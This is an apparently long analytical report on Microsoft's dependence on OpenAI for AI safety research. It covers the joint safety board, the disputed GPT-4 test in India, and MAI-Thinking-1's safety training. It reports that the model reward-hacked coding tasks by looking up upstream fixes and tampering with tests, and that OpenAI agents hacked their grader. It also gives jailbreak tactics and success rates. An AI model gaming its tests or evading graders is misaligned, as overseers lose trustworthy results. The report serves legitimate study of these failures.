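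Commentators took that last phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, says so outright, and Willison agrees a little more cautiously. Under the October 2025 terms, AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue payments. The April terms abolished the exclusive rights and gave the payments a fixed end date, so the commentators reason that a declaration of AGI would no longer change either. Willison notes that as recently as February 2026, the two companies had said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged.

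The commentators are probably right about the money and the exclusive rights. But the April announcement does not mention research IP, so Microsoft might still lose access to OpenAI's confidential methods and internal models if the panel verified AGI.

The April terms have mixed effects on safety research. Microsoft can now plan on using OpenAI's models until 2032 however capable they become, which gives it more reason to care how very capable models behave. But its competitors can sell the same models. If Microsoft spent heavily on finding a dangerous flaw in one of them and OpenAI fixed it, every cloud company selling that model would benefit equally. Under the exclusive licence, Microsoft would have kept more of the benefit.

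### Whether the ban took away the reason to study these models

The idea that a company barred from building AGI would not bother to study it has some merit. Much alignment research happens during training, when developers can change how a model turns out, and its findings are most useful to whoever trains the next model. Researchers who want to work on the hardest cases will also prefer a lab that is allowed to create them. If Microsoft's AI teams were short of computing power because OpenAI had it, anyone at Microsoft who wanted to run large alignment experiments would have been short of it too.

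But the ban cannot explain everything. Microsoft was putting OpenAI's models into its own products, and customers whose assistant misbehaved would have complained to Microsoft. It also had smaller models of its own. The Decoder reports that Microsoft began developing alternatives, including the Phi family, after the failure of Arrakis, a cheaper model that OpenAI was supposed to supply. Researchers can do a lot of alignment work on small models. For example, they can train one to have a hidden flaw and then test whether a colleague can find it. Universities do this sort of research with far less money than Microsoft has.

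Microsoft also agreed to the ban, accepting limits on its own research in a deal that gave it access to OpenAI's, against the advice of its co-founder. The ban is therefore partly a result of the decision to rely on OpenAI, and it shouldn't be counted as a separate explanation of Microsoft's record. It does show how much Microsoft relied on OpenAI. If Microsoft's leaders had thought the company had to be able to do frontier safety research itself, they would presumably have bargained harder over a clause that made this more difficult.

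The publication figures from Strauss and colleagues and from AI Lab Watch describe Microsoft before the ban ended, so they cannot show what the company does when it is free to build whatever it likes.

### What Microsoft could do with OpenAI's models

Microsoft has had copies of OpenAI's models since at least 2020. In October of that year, Altman texted Musk that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, to use in Microsoft's own products. He added that OpenAI could still release its work itself. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (The Verge, 2026) includes the message.

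The October 2025 summary lists model weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models as outside research IP. It states that Microsoft "retains" its rights to them, which implies that Microsoft already had those rights. With these rights, a research team could do far more than an ordinary customer can. It could record what goes on inside a model as it answers a question, as Microsoft's TaskTracker does to catch hidden instructions, or train the model further to see how easily its safety training can be undone.

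The contract probably left Microsoft able to do a lot of frontier safety research on OpenAI's models, though a few things could still have hindered it.

A licence to use a model commercially may not permit experimenting on it and publishing the results. The published terms do not make this clear. OpenAI would have had good reasons to object to a paper explaining how to remove the safeguards from its flagship model. As OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft would also have had good reasons not to write such a paper.

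Training data could be another obstacle. It is unclear from the October summary whether research IP includes it. The teams that succeeded in the hidden-objective experiment had both the training data and the weights. Weights alone would have helped, but Microsoft's researchers might have found the job much harder than OpenAI's would.

A company's researchers also may not have access to everything the company has. The weights of a leading model would be very valuable to a thief, and the engineers who run it for customers may be almost the only people with access. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a well-known Microsoft Research paper from March 2023, gives some idea of how this worked. In it, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues described testing an early version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. Very few people outside OpenAI had this access, but the researchers studied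 the model by giving it written prompts and judging its answers, and they did not know the full details of its training data.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" mainly examined how capable GPT-4 was. It concluded that the model could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of AGI, which was awkward for Microsoft's employees to publish, given what AGI meant in the contract. The paper is relevant to Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI because Microsoft's researchers got early access to the most powerful model of its day and used it mostly to measure what it could do. The form of access partly explains this, because prompts are enough for testing capabilities, while many questions about a model's hidden aims require examining its internals. This is only one paper, and other teams at Microsoft may have had deeper access that they never wrote about.

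The last obstacle was that OpenAI did not always share what it knew. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that when Suleyman's team tried to reproduce OpenAI's models, he complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations, and raised the matter with Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. OpenAI shared information so selectively that Microsoft's teams struggled to understand techniques such as chain-of-thought, the written working that reasoning models produce. These complaints were about building models, but the same knowledge is useful for safety. Knowing how developers trained a model to reason can help researchers tell whether its written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

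Nadella gave a more confident account in November 2023, after OpenAI's board had briefly dismissed Altman. He told New York magazine that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Microsoft had all the intellectual property rights and "all the capability" it needed. The American Bazaar reports that lawyers asked him about the remark at the trial. His actions that weekend suggest that he did not think the rights were enough. Within hours, Microsoft set up a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to take in Altman and his staff, and it put the cost of absorbing the OpenAI team at roughly $25 billion. Microsoft would have had little reason to consider paying that much for people whose knowledge it already had.

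If Microsoft relied on OpenAI for frontier safety research, it was probably more because it saw no pressing need to do the research itself than because the contract prevented it. That makes the reliance explanation harder to tell apart from the commercial one. A company that could have studied the hidden aims of OpenAI's models, but decided that OpenAI was already handling the matter, would have behaved in much the same way as one that never thought the question worth much money.

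### Anthropic, and who is responsible for safety

Microsoft now works with Anthropic as well. David Berry, an analyst Foley quotes, sees this as a way for Microsoft to reduce its exposure to OpenAI, and considers Anthropic arguably the industry leader. Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI explicitly allows such partnerships by letting Microsoft pursue AGI with third parties.

Far more is public about Microsoft's terms with OpenAI than about its terms with Anthropic, mainly because of Musk's lawsuit. What Microsoft could learn about Claude's safety depends on whether it holds the model's weights or only sends requests to a system that Anthropic controls. If it only sends requests, its researchers would have no more access than an ordinary customer.

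Having a second partner could lead Microsoft to do either more or less safety research of its own. Anthropic is near the top of most counts of frontier safety research, so Microsoft may feel even less need to do any. But offering several labs' models also gives Microsoft a commercial reason to test them all in the same way, because customers will want to know which is safest and cannot rely on each lab's account of its own product. This would encourage evaluation more than research on how to train a model to have the right aims.

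None of the published terms from 2025 or 2026 requires either Microsoft or OpenAI to do safety research. Foley puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13 billion. Some of that presumably helped pay for OpenAI's safety work, but the announcements earmark none of it for that. The full contracts are much longer than the summaries and may contain duties that neither company has made public.

Public documents that assign responsibility for safety place it within OpenAI. The day before the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI finished signing a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) about its change of corporate structure. Under the memorandum, a safety and security committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent oversees how the company develops and releases its models. Microsoft's known part in such decisions was through a separate joint board with OpenAI, which reviewed certain models before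 release.

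## The joint Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Through the Deployment Safety Board, a joint review body with OpenAI, Microsoft took some responsibility for the safety of models that OpenAI had trained. Microsoft's description of the board mentions only reviews, not joint safety research. Microsoft seems to have bypassed the board at least once, when it tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022.

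### How the board reviewed a model

Microsoft (2023) described the board in its October statement to the UK government. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021 because, Microsoft wrote, they expected to need a "comprehensive pre-release review process focused on AI safety and alignment", well before any law required one.

The companies first agreed on capability thresholds at which a model would need a review. The review was supposed to happen before the model's first release or before its "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in a product such as Bing. Staff at both companies prepared detailed documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. They included adversarial testing and third-party evaluations where the companies thought it appropriate. The review also covered "model capability discovery", or finding out what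 the model could do.

By October 2023, several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. Microsoft then ran a second review, without OpenAI, of each product that used a model. At that stage it could add filters and other protections and check whether they worked.

Before the limited preview of Bing Chat, its chatbot built on GPT-4, Microsoft worked with OpenAI to red team the underlying model rather than relying only on OpenAI's account of how it behaved. A separate team of experts then spent several rounds trying to make the chatbot misbehave, and other testers looked for harm that might arise in ordinary use by people with no bad intentions.

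Microsoft's description of the board doesn't give the thresholds for review, so outsiders can't tell which models were too weak to need one. It also doesn't name the board's members, explain how they reached decisions, or say whether one company could block a release that the other wanted. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, co-chaired the council that handled difficult questions about responsible AI within the company, but it is unclear whether either sat on the joint board.

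In later disputes, both a Microsoft spokesman and the company's critics described the board, or a forerunner of it, as approving releases. This suggests that the board was meant to give permission, not just advice. It is unclear what would have happened to a company that went ahead without permission.

The 2023 statement gives no sign that the board commissioned research. Staff at the two companies did the testing and wrote it up, and the board reviewed their reports. Capability discovery is the closest to frontier safety research, because finding out whether a model has a dangerous ability can be hard and sometimes requires new methods. But a company can test a model well enough to decide whether to release it without producing anything that helps others test theirs. A review just before release also comes too late for the alignment research that happens during training.

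In September 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI released a joint study of text-to-image models. They used red teaming to understand how such models fail and also considered longer-term harms to fairness. Most of this work is closer to product safety than to alignment research, but it shows that the partnership allowed joint research when both companies wanted it.

Microsoft made a different promise about models it might train itself. Before releasing a new and highly capable one, it would have independent experts test it for dangerous capabilities, including in biosecurity and cybersecurity. This fits the reliance explanation fairly well, since Microsoft expected to organise more of this work once it was the developer. But this was only a plan, and Microsoft made it as part of a set of voluntary commitments in July 2023, so it may reflect political pressure as much as Microsoft's priorities.

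### The GPT-4 test in India

According to a commenter on *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The disputed test took place between those dates.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the joint board's approval first. The board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then, he said, did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version more widely.

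Kokotajlo's wording made clear that much of this was second-hand. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied the accusation, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, defended the company's safety record in general terms, but the statement quoted in the article did not address India. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gave the accusation little weight, which was reasonable at the time, because it was the only specific complaint in the article and Microsoft denied it.

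The accusation became more credible after Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal investigated Sam Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI. According to Windows Central's summary of her findings, *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, Microsoft released a test of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. One of OpenAI's independent directors learned of it from an employee after a directors' meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it.

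Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a fuller account in The New Yorker on April 7, 2026. They drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). They named the director as Tasha McCauley and reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told them the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed, after the article came out, that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

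### Where the accounts conflict

Microsoft has given three different answers about which models it tested in India. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, based on "earlier models". In June 2024 it said it had used no OpenAI models, and in April 2026 it reportedly said it had used GPT-4. The first and last answers are compatible, because Microsoft could have started with an older model and switched to GPT-4 two years later. The 2024 answer contradicts the 2026 one. Shaw may have been misinformed, or may have confused the earlier tests with the later one.

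Microsoft probably tested GPT-4 in India. The evidence that Microsoft confirmed this is second-hand, but the confirmation agrees with what Kokotajlo and Hagey had reported, and Microsoft had little to gain from admitting to something it hadn't done.

It is harder to tell how much OpenAI knew. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI advised against the test, yet its leadership did not hear about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if "leadership" means the directors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, summarises Hagey's article more harshly than Windows Central does, and writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch the test without the joint board's approval. Thezvi is a strong critic of Altman and thinks the directors were right to dismiss him. Windows Central's summary implies only that Altman knew about the test by the time of the directors' meeting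 and did not mention it. If Altman did allow the test, Microsoft could fairly say that it had OpenAI's permission in some form, though not the joint board's.

Kokotajlo says the board then did nothing to stop the wider release, and Shaw says a predecessor of the board approved it. These accounts also seem to conflict, but they may describe the same event. If both are right, the reviewers knew the chatbot had behaved strangely in India and approved it anyway. They might have had good reasons, such as fixes Microsoft had made in the meantime, but any such fixes were not enough. In February 2023 the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape its search engine and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported soon afterwards that users in India appeared to have met this side of the chatbot months earlier.

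Shaw's mention of a predecessor seems to conflict with Microsoft's 2023 statement, in which the company wrote that the Deployment Safety Board's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through them. The companies may have reorganised or renamed the board after that review. If so, Microsoft might argue that the Deployment Safety Board's rules did not yet apply in 2022. That defence would be weak, because Microsoft presented the GPT-4 review as an example of the board's work.

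### What Altman reportedly told the directors

Hagey also reported that Altman had misstated what the joint board approved. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. This claim is separate from the one about India, although both involve GPT-4 and came up in accounts of Altman's dismissal.

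The panel was OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, calls it OpenAI's "joint safety committee with Microsoft", and thezvi calls it the joint safety board. Both descriptions go back to Hagey, so they are not independent confirmations. But OpenAI's own safety and security committee, the body most easily confused with the panel, did not exist until 2024.

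If Toner was right, the joint board may have turned down two of the three enhancements, which would be the best evidence that it sometimes refused permission. It may instead not have considered them yet, and it isn't clear from either summary which happened. Kokotajlo's impression was that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely slowed anything down.

Another dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. According to Windows Central, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had a screenshot in which Altman indicated that the legal department thought Turbo did not need to go through the joint board. OpenAI's top lawyer denied having said so. In the 2026 trial, Elon Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released Turbo without any safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported. The lawyer asked an expert witness to assume this, and the witness was not there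 to judge whether it was true.

Even thezvi thinks it was "not crazy" to leave the joint board out of the decision on Turbo, and objects mainly to the alleged lie about the lawyer. An updated model may be only slightly more capable than one the board has already approved. Clear thresholds would settle whether such a model needs another review, but if the reports are right, OpenAI's executives were unsure whether Turbo needed one.

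In both the India case and that of the three enhancements, OpenAI's directors seem to have depended on Altman to tell them what the joint board had approved. They learned what had happened from an employee's remark and from Toner's own inquiries. Directors would normally expect to hear directly when a partner skips a safety review, so the joint board probably had no reliable way of reporting to them. These accounts don't show whether Microsoft's directors knew more.

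### The board since 2023, and the search for others like it

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists. Shaw referred to it in June 2024 and mentioned a predecessor, which implies that the companies had a later form of the board at that time. Microsoft has since described reviews that it runs itself. Its 2025 transparency report describes reviewing products before release and red teaming them, with particular attention to high-impact and higher-risk uses. Its current framework for frontier models also requires further review of any model that Microsoft rates as a high or critical risk. Microsoft may run these reviews alongside the joint board or may have replaced the board with them. The terms that the companies published in October 2025 don't mention the board.

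The April 2026 agreement made a board of only two companies a less natural arrangement. A day after agreeing to the new terms with Microsoft, OpenAI announced a deal to offer its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Indian Express' *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT*. Amazon's customers benefit from Microsoft and OpenAI's joint review if it still covers each new model before its first release, though Amazon has no part in it. If the two companies review only what Microsoft sells, those customers depend on OpenAI's tests and whatever checks Amazon does itself.

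A search found no equivalent board between Amazon and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, or Microsoft and Anthropic. This is weak evidence that none exists, because companies don't have to announce such boards. Microsoft's statement to the UK government came two years after the processes it described began, and many of the details of how they worked in practice came out only through former employees and reporters.

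### How far Microsoft deferred to OpenAI

The India test counts against the simplest version of the reliance explanation, in which Microsoft trusted OpenAI to know what was safe and so saw no need to study the question itself. According to the New Yorker, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft ran it anyway.

Microsoft seems to have done much the same a few months later. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* reports that Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023 despite a warning from OpenAI. A commenter on *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* says that OpenAI had advised against launching so early, and that Microsoft went ahead partly because it resented ChatGPT for drawing attention away from it. The motive is hearsay, and some of these accounts may describe the same warning. But if Microsoft overruled even one such warning,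 that would show it decided for itself when to release.

Microsoft may not have waited for OpenAI's safety work either. Another commenter in the same discussion guesses that Microsoft took GPT-4 in August 2022, straight after its main training run, and trained it further separately from OpenAI. OpenAI spent about six months training its own version on human feedback before releasing it. The commenter cites the timing and Bing's tendency to repeat itself, which is more typical of a model that has had little of this further training. If the guess is right, it would explain why Bing's chatbot behaved so much worse than ChatGPT.

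If the guess is right, Microsoft took an unfinished model without the safety work, then did some alignment training of its own and did not do it very well. Microsoft relied on OpenAI for the model, but OpenAI's safety research could protect Microsoft's customers only if Microsoft waited for it and used it.

Bing Chat was Microsoft's own product, and its embarrassing public failures gave the company an unusually strong commercial reason to study why models go wrong. Microsoft responded mainly with product safety work. At first it limited users to five messages per conversation and 50 per day, because the chatbot went wrong in long conversations. The 2023 statement also lists content filters, written instructions to guide the model, references to source websites and a gradual release. Microsoft could take these sensible measures without understanding why the model had declared its love for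 a journalist.

This fits the commercial explanation slightly better than the reliance explanation. A company that wants a working product will take the cheapest fix that works, and limiting conversation length costs far less than a research programme. But Microsoft may have thought the cheap fix was sufficient because it relied on OpenAI and could expect it to supply a better-behaved model soon.

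Microsoft could also have relied on OpenAI's research while ignoring its advice about releases. If so, the India test would be a reason to doubt Microsoft's caution but wouldn't show who it expected to do the research. The test does make it harder to believe that Microsoft deliberately left safety to people it considered better judges of it.

By Kokotajlo's account, OpenAI shared responsibility with Microsoft, because a board on which OpenAI was represented let the wider release go ahead. He made his accusation as part of a complaint about OpenAI's own recklessness. He was one of nine current and former OpenAI employees who raised concerns together, and the New York Times noted that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism. Such people were evidently not enough to make OpenAI enforce the review, but they helped make its failure public.

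## Microsoft's own models and the safety work done on them

Microsoft's move to its own models has brought more safety testing and much more policy, but little published research on severe harm. The fullest evidence comes from MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft trained from scratch and introduced in June 2026. Microsoft has explained in detail how it taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The company did not run dangerous-capability tests for that release, and its account of the safety testing does not cover whether the model would deceive people or resist their control.

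### The models so far

Microsoft was training a language model called MAI-1 in 2024. It later released the MAI-Image models, which make pictures from written prompts. In November 2025, soon after the new agreement with OpenAI lifted the ban on pursuing AGI, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team. MAI-Thinking-1 came out about seven months later.

Microsoft AI, the division Suleyman runs, describes the model in a 109-page technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*. The model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and Microsoft AI aims it mainly at maths, coding and office work. Business customers could try it in a public preview from August, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*.

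Developers often train a new model partly on the answers of an older, stronger one, which is called distillation. Microsoft AI did not distill MAI-Thinking-1 from any other company's model, and it tried to keep AI-written text out of the main training data. The model therefore shows what safety training Microsoft does when no partner lab has done it first.

Microsoft still depended on OpenAI in small ways. It used OpenAI's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model to read, and OpenAI's models to grade some of the test answers. Neither would have given MAI-Thinking-1 any of OpenAI's safety training.

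### Whether Microsoft has trained a frontier model

A lack of safety research would count against the reliance explanation only if Microsoft's own models were close to the frontier. One way to judge how close they are is by how much computation went into training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's weights and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Two of the six produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the weights. MAI-Thinking-1 has 962 billion weights but uses only 34.7 billion for any one token, because much of the model consists of separate "experts" and only a few of them work on each token. It trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning began, which gives:

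6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so MAI-Thinking-1 used roughly a third as much computation. That is also below the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But the estimate for MAI-Thinking-1 leaves out reinforcement learning, and Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 chips. Reinforcement learning could have added the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations needed to reach the threshold.

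Training computation alone is a poor guide to a model's ability, since developers now get far more out of each operation than they did when OpenAI trained GPT-4. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8%, close to the 53.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but behind the 57.7% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 46.0% against GPT-5.4's 75.1%. The model was good but some way behind the best in June 2026, and Microsoft AI acknowledges that it "does not lead the field".

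By November the gap may have been much smaller, at least for programming. That month Microsoft launched MAI Code 2, which reached 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 and 98% of that of GPT-6.1 Sol in the company's internal tests, according to InfoCity's *Microsoft выпустил ИИ-модель MAI Code 2* (2026). It costs customers a twentieth as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and two-fifths as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. The performance figures come from the company selling the model and cover only programming. If they are roughly right, though, Microsoft now has something close to a frontier model for writing software, and it plans to put the new models into GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365. The safety record of MAI-Thinking-1 predates this launch, so it is only preliminary evidence.

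### How Microsoft trained the model to behave

Most of the safety training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. Microsoft AI trained three specialist versions of the model this way, one in maths and science, one in coding and using software tools, and one in being helpful and safe. It then trained a single model on the specialists' best answers and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning on safety, unnecessary refusals and style.

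Microsoft AI wanted the model to give helpful answers that comply with company policy, so it counted two kinds of failure: helping with something the model should refuse, and refusing a legitimate request. The training prompts included harmful requests, written by human red teamers and automated attack programs, and borderline requests that touch on a sensitive subject but deserve an answer.

One of the scores came from a separate model that Microsoft AI had trained to predict which answers people prefer. In an audit, this model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the answers that broke the safety policy. Evidently, an answer can be well written and thorough but still dangerous. If Microsoft AI had simply averaged its scores, some of these answers would have received a good overall score, and the model being trained would have learned to produce more of them.

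Microsoft AI therefore made safety a condition instead of one score among several. An AI judge first checks whether an answer complies with the policy. If it doesn't, the answer gets the lowest possible score, however good it is otherwise. This method is alignment research by Strauss and colleagues' broad definition, and other developers could copy it. Any company would also need to work this out before selling a chatbot.

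The training for honesty took a similar approach. Confident, correct answers scored highest, confident, wrong answers scored lowest, and declining to answer was neutral. This should make the model more willing to admit that it doesn't know something, but it does not address deception, in which a model misleads people about something it knows.

The report's coding section describes the work closest to the centre of alignment research. Microsoft AI trained the model to fix real bugs from public software projects and rewarded it when its fix passed a set of tests. The model found ways to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. It searched the internet and the project's version history for the fix the project's programmers had made, and it tampered with the tests.

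Microsoft AI caught the cheating by having another AI model monitor the attempts and people check the ones it flagged. The company then cut off or restricted internet access, deleted the later history from each project and, before marking the model's work, restored any test files it had changed. The company concedes that some ways of cheating are still hard to prevent, such as altering the program that runs the tests.

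The model clearly pursued something its makers did not intend, and they detected it. Such behavior can become serious in more capable systems. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked into the system that was grading them without being asked to. But Microsoft AI's remedies mostly removed opportunities to cheat. They improved the training but did not show whether the model would cheat again if it found a new way to. An alignment researcher would also want to know whether a model that has learned to cheat at coding behaves worse in other situations.

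### How the model did in Microsoft's tests

Microsoft AI built a collection of about 9,500 jailbreak prompts and tried them on its own model and three competitors. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple change to a harmful request | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
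| Several changes combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Attacks that adapt to the model's replies | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

MAI-Thinking-1 did about as well as the partner labs' models, which is respectable for a team that started from nothing. But the comparison is not quite fair to either side. The competitors' results include the filters their makers run around the models, which should improve their scores, and Microsoft AI trained its model on attacks from some of the same programs it used to build the test.

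Microsoft AI also compared its model with Sonnet 4.6 on how well it refused dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones. MAI-Thinking-1 had the better balance in five of eight subject areas. It improved most on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, on self-harm, and on elections and politics. AI judges graded the responses against Microsoft's own policies, so a competitor with different rules about what to refuse would have lost marks where those rules differed.

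Every release candidate must reach a minimum score on a fixed set of safety tests and do no worse than the last accepted version. To set the minimum, Microsoft AI plots the versions it has trained and looks for the point where further gains in safety start to cause too many unnecessary refusals or too large a drop in quality. The minimum therefore depends on what the team can currently achieve. That is sensible for everyday harms, where a company has to make some trade-off, but it would be a bad way to decide how much help with a biological weapon is acceptable, because the answer doesn't depend on how hard the problem is to fix.

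Microsoft AI's human red teamers looked for problems that the automated tests had missed. Over fifteen rounds, they worked through more than 2,170 scenarios, each with a harmful goal and a conversation of five to ten turns. The tactics that worked best were familiar, such as presenting the request as part of a novel, claiming to be a professional, or starting with an innocent question and gradually asking for more. Microsoft AI fed the findings back into training. Attack success in its priority areas fell by roughly 22% overall, with a larger fall for jailbreaks (about 44%) than for attacks related to mental health (about 20%). Microsoft AI doesn't give the starting rates, so it isn't clear how often such attacks still work.

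Microsoft's company-wide AI Red Team and some outside vendors, which the report does not name, also tested the model independently of its developers. They found that it was weak against a program that writes an attack, reads the reply, and keeps refining whatever seems most promising. It also reliably refused certain requests in English but complied with them in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer or Malay. Microsoft AI trained the model further on both problems and says that this greatly reduced the first weakness and closed much of the gap between languages.

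Independent testing clearly did some good here, but the Red Team belongs to Microsoft, and outsiders can't judge the expertise of unnamed vendors. The only outside evaluator the report names, Surge AI, supplied people to rate how helpful the answers were. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 in 49% of comparisons and Sonnet 4.6 in 45%.

### The tests that Microsoft left out

According to the technical report, structured dangerous-capability evaluations were "out of scope for this release". These include tests of uplift, which measure how much a model adds to what a malicious person could do without it.

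The model's good results on chemical and biological weapons measure how reliably it refuses, not how much it could help someone who got past the refusal. More than a quarter of the adaptive jailbreaks succeeded. How much that matters depends on what the model knows about weapons, and Microsoft AI has not published a capability test for that. The report's cybersecurity benchmark checks whether the model writes insecure code by accident, not whether it could break into a computer.

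The safety sections also describe no test of whether the model deceives its operators, hides what it is doing, or resists attempts to stop it. Such behaviour would most likely appear when a model is using software tools, not just producing text. Microsoft AI excluded tool use from its internal red teaming, which is odd because it trained the model to edit files and run commands and advertises it for that purpose.

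Those sections also don't describe a check for the test awareness that Microsoft's researchers have found in reasoning models, although MAI-Thinking-1 is a reasoning model and its safety record consists largely of evaluations. The company's research on the subject doesn't seem to have reached the team preparing the model for release, or at least not in a form the team thought worth reporting.

If MAI-Thinking-1 counts as highly capable, leaving out the dangerous-capability tests seems inconsistent with the outside testing that Microsoft (2023) promised in its voluntary commitments. Microsoft promised summaries only to "key stakeholders", so it might have done some testing later and told only them.

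Microsoft could reply that the model was not strong enough to need such tests. Its Frontier Governance Framework, first published in February 2025 and revised a year later, covers only capabilities that could cause very large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists the framework among the policies for MAI models, but only "where applicable". Stronger models were already on sale in June, so another model of this standard probably added little danger. This defence is reasonable, but Microsoft AI doesn't make it in the report, and a developer can't be sure what a new model can do without testing it.

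The report does not mention the American or British government testing institutes among the model's independent red teamers. They might still have tested it under their agreements with Microsoft, but they could also do the agreed work on other companies' models.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* covers safety in two sentences, one describing the company's principles and the other referring the reader to the technical report. In place of an acceptable use policy, the card has the line "The provider has not supplied this information", although the provider is Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their safety testing in the equivalent documents. Microsoft does give the substance in its technical report, but that report is more than a hundred pages long, and most customers will never read it. They are more likely to see the card, and a customer who read only the card would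 not learn that Microsoft had skipped the dangerous-capability tests.

### The draft Code of Conduct

In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a document that takes loss of control much more seriously. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page draft of a "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for the company's models. The public had six weeks to comment. Microsoft AI planned to publish a revised version late in 2026 and use it in developing models from 2027.

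The Code ranks itself first among the instructions a model receives, followed by the policies of the business running the model and then the wishes of the user. Neither the business nor the user can switch off the Absolute Constraints or the Human Control Requirements. The Absolute Constraints forbid help with things such as weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation and unlawful surveillance. The Human Control Requirements oblige a model to let people interrupt, correct or shut it down. They also forbid it to set itself new goals, give itself more access, hide its actions from human auditors, or carry on after its authorisation has expired.

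Under the Code, a model should fail a task that it can complete only by breaking a rule. The Code also requires models to keep their written reasoning, and their messages to other AI systems, understandable to people (InfoCom, *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI*, 2026). The aim is to let researchers or automated monitors follow what a model is doing. Microsoft accepts that its models may be less general, less autonomous or less capable as a result.

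A model trained to follow these rules would be safer in the ways that the tests of MAI-Thinking-1 did not cover. But Microsoft had not trained any of its models on the Code when it published the draft. A rule that a model must accept being shut down is easy to write, but alignment researchers try to work out how to make a capable model follow it reliably, including in situations nobody anticipated, and how to tell whether they have succeeded.

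Microsoft seems well aware of this. It asked the public, among other questions, "how can we better cement the right values in our models?", as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. That is close to the central question of alignment research. Microsoft deserves credit for asking it openly, though one would normally expect a developer of this size to offer experiments of its own as part of an answer.

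Microsoft also writes in the draft that training models to imitate consciousness makes them harder to contain, control and align. Anthropic, by contrast, says in its constitution for Claude that it is uncertain whether its models have any moral status. Microsoft could test its claim on its own models by training one version that denies having feelings and another that professes them, then comparing how readily each accepts correction.

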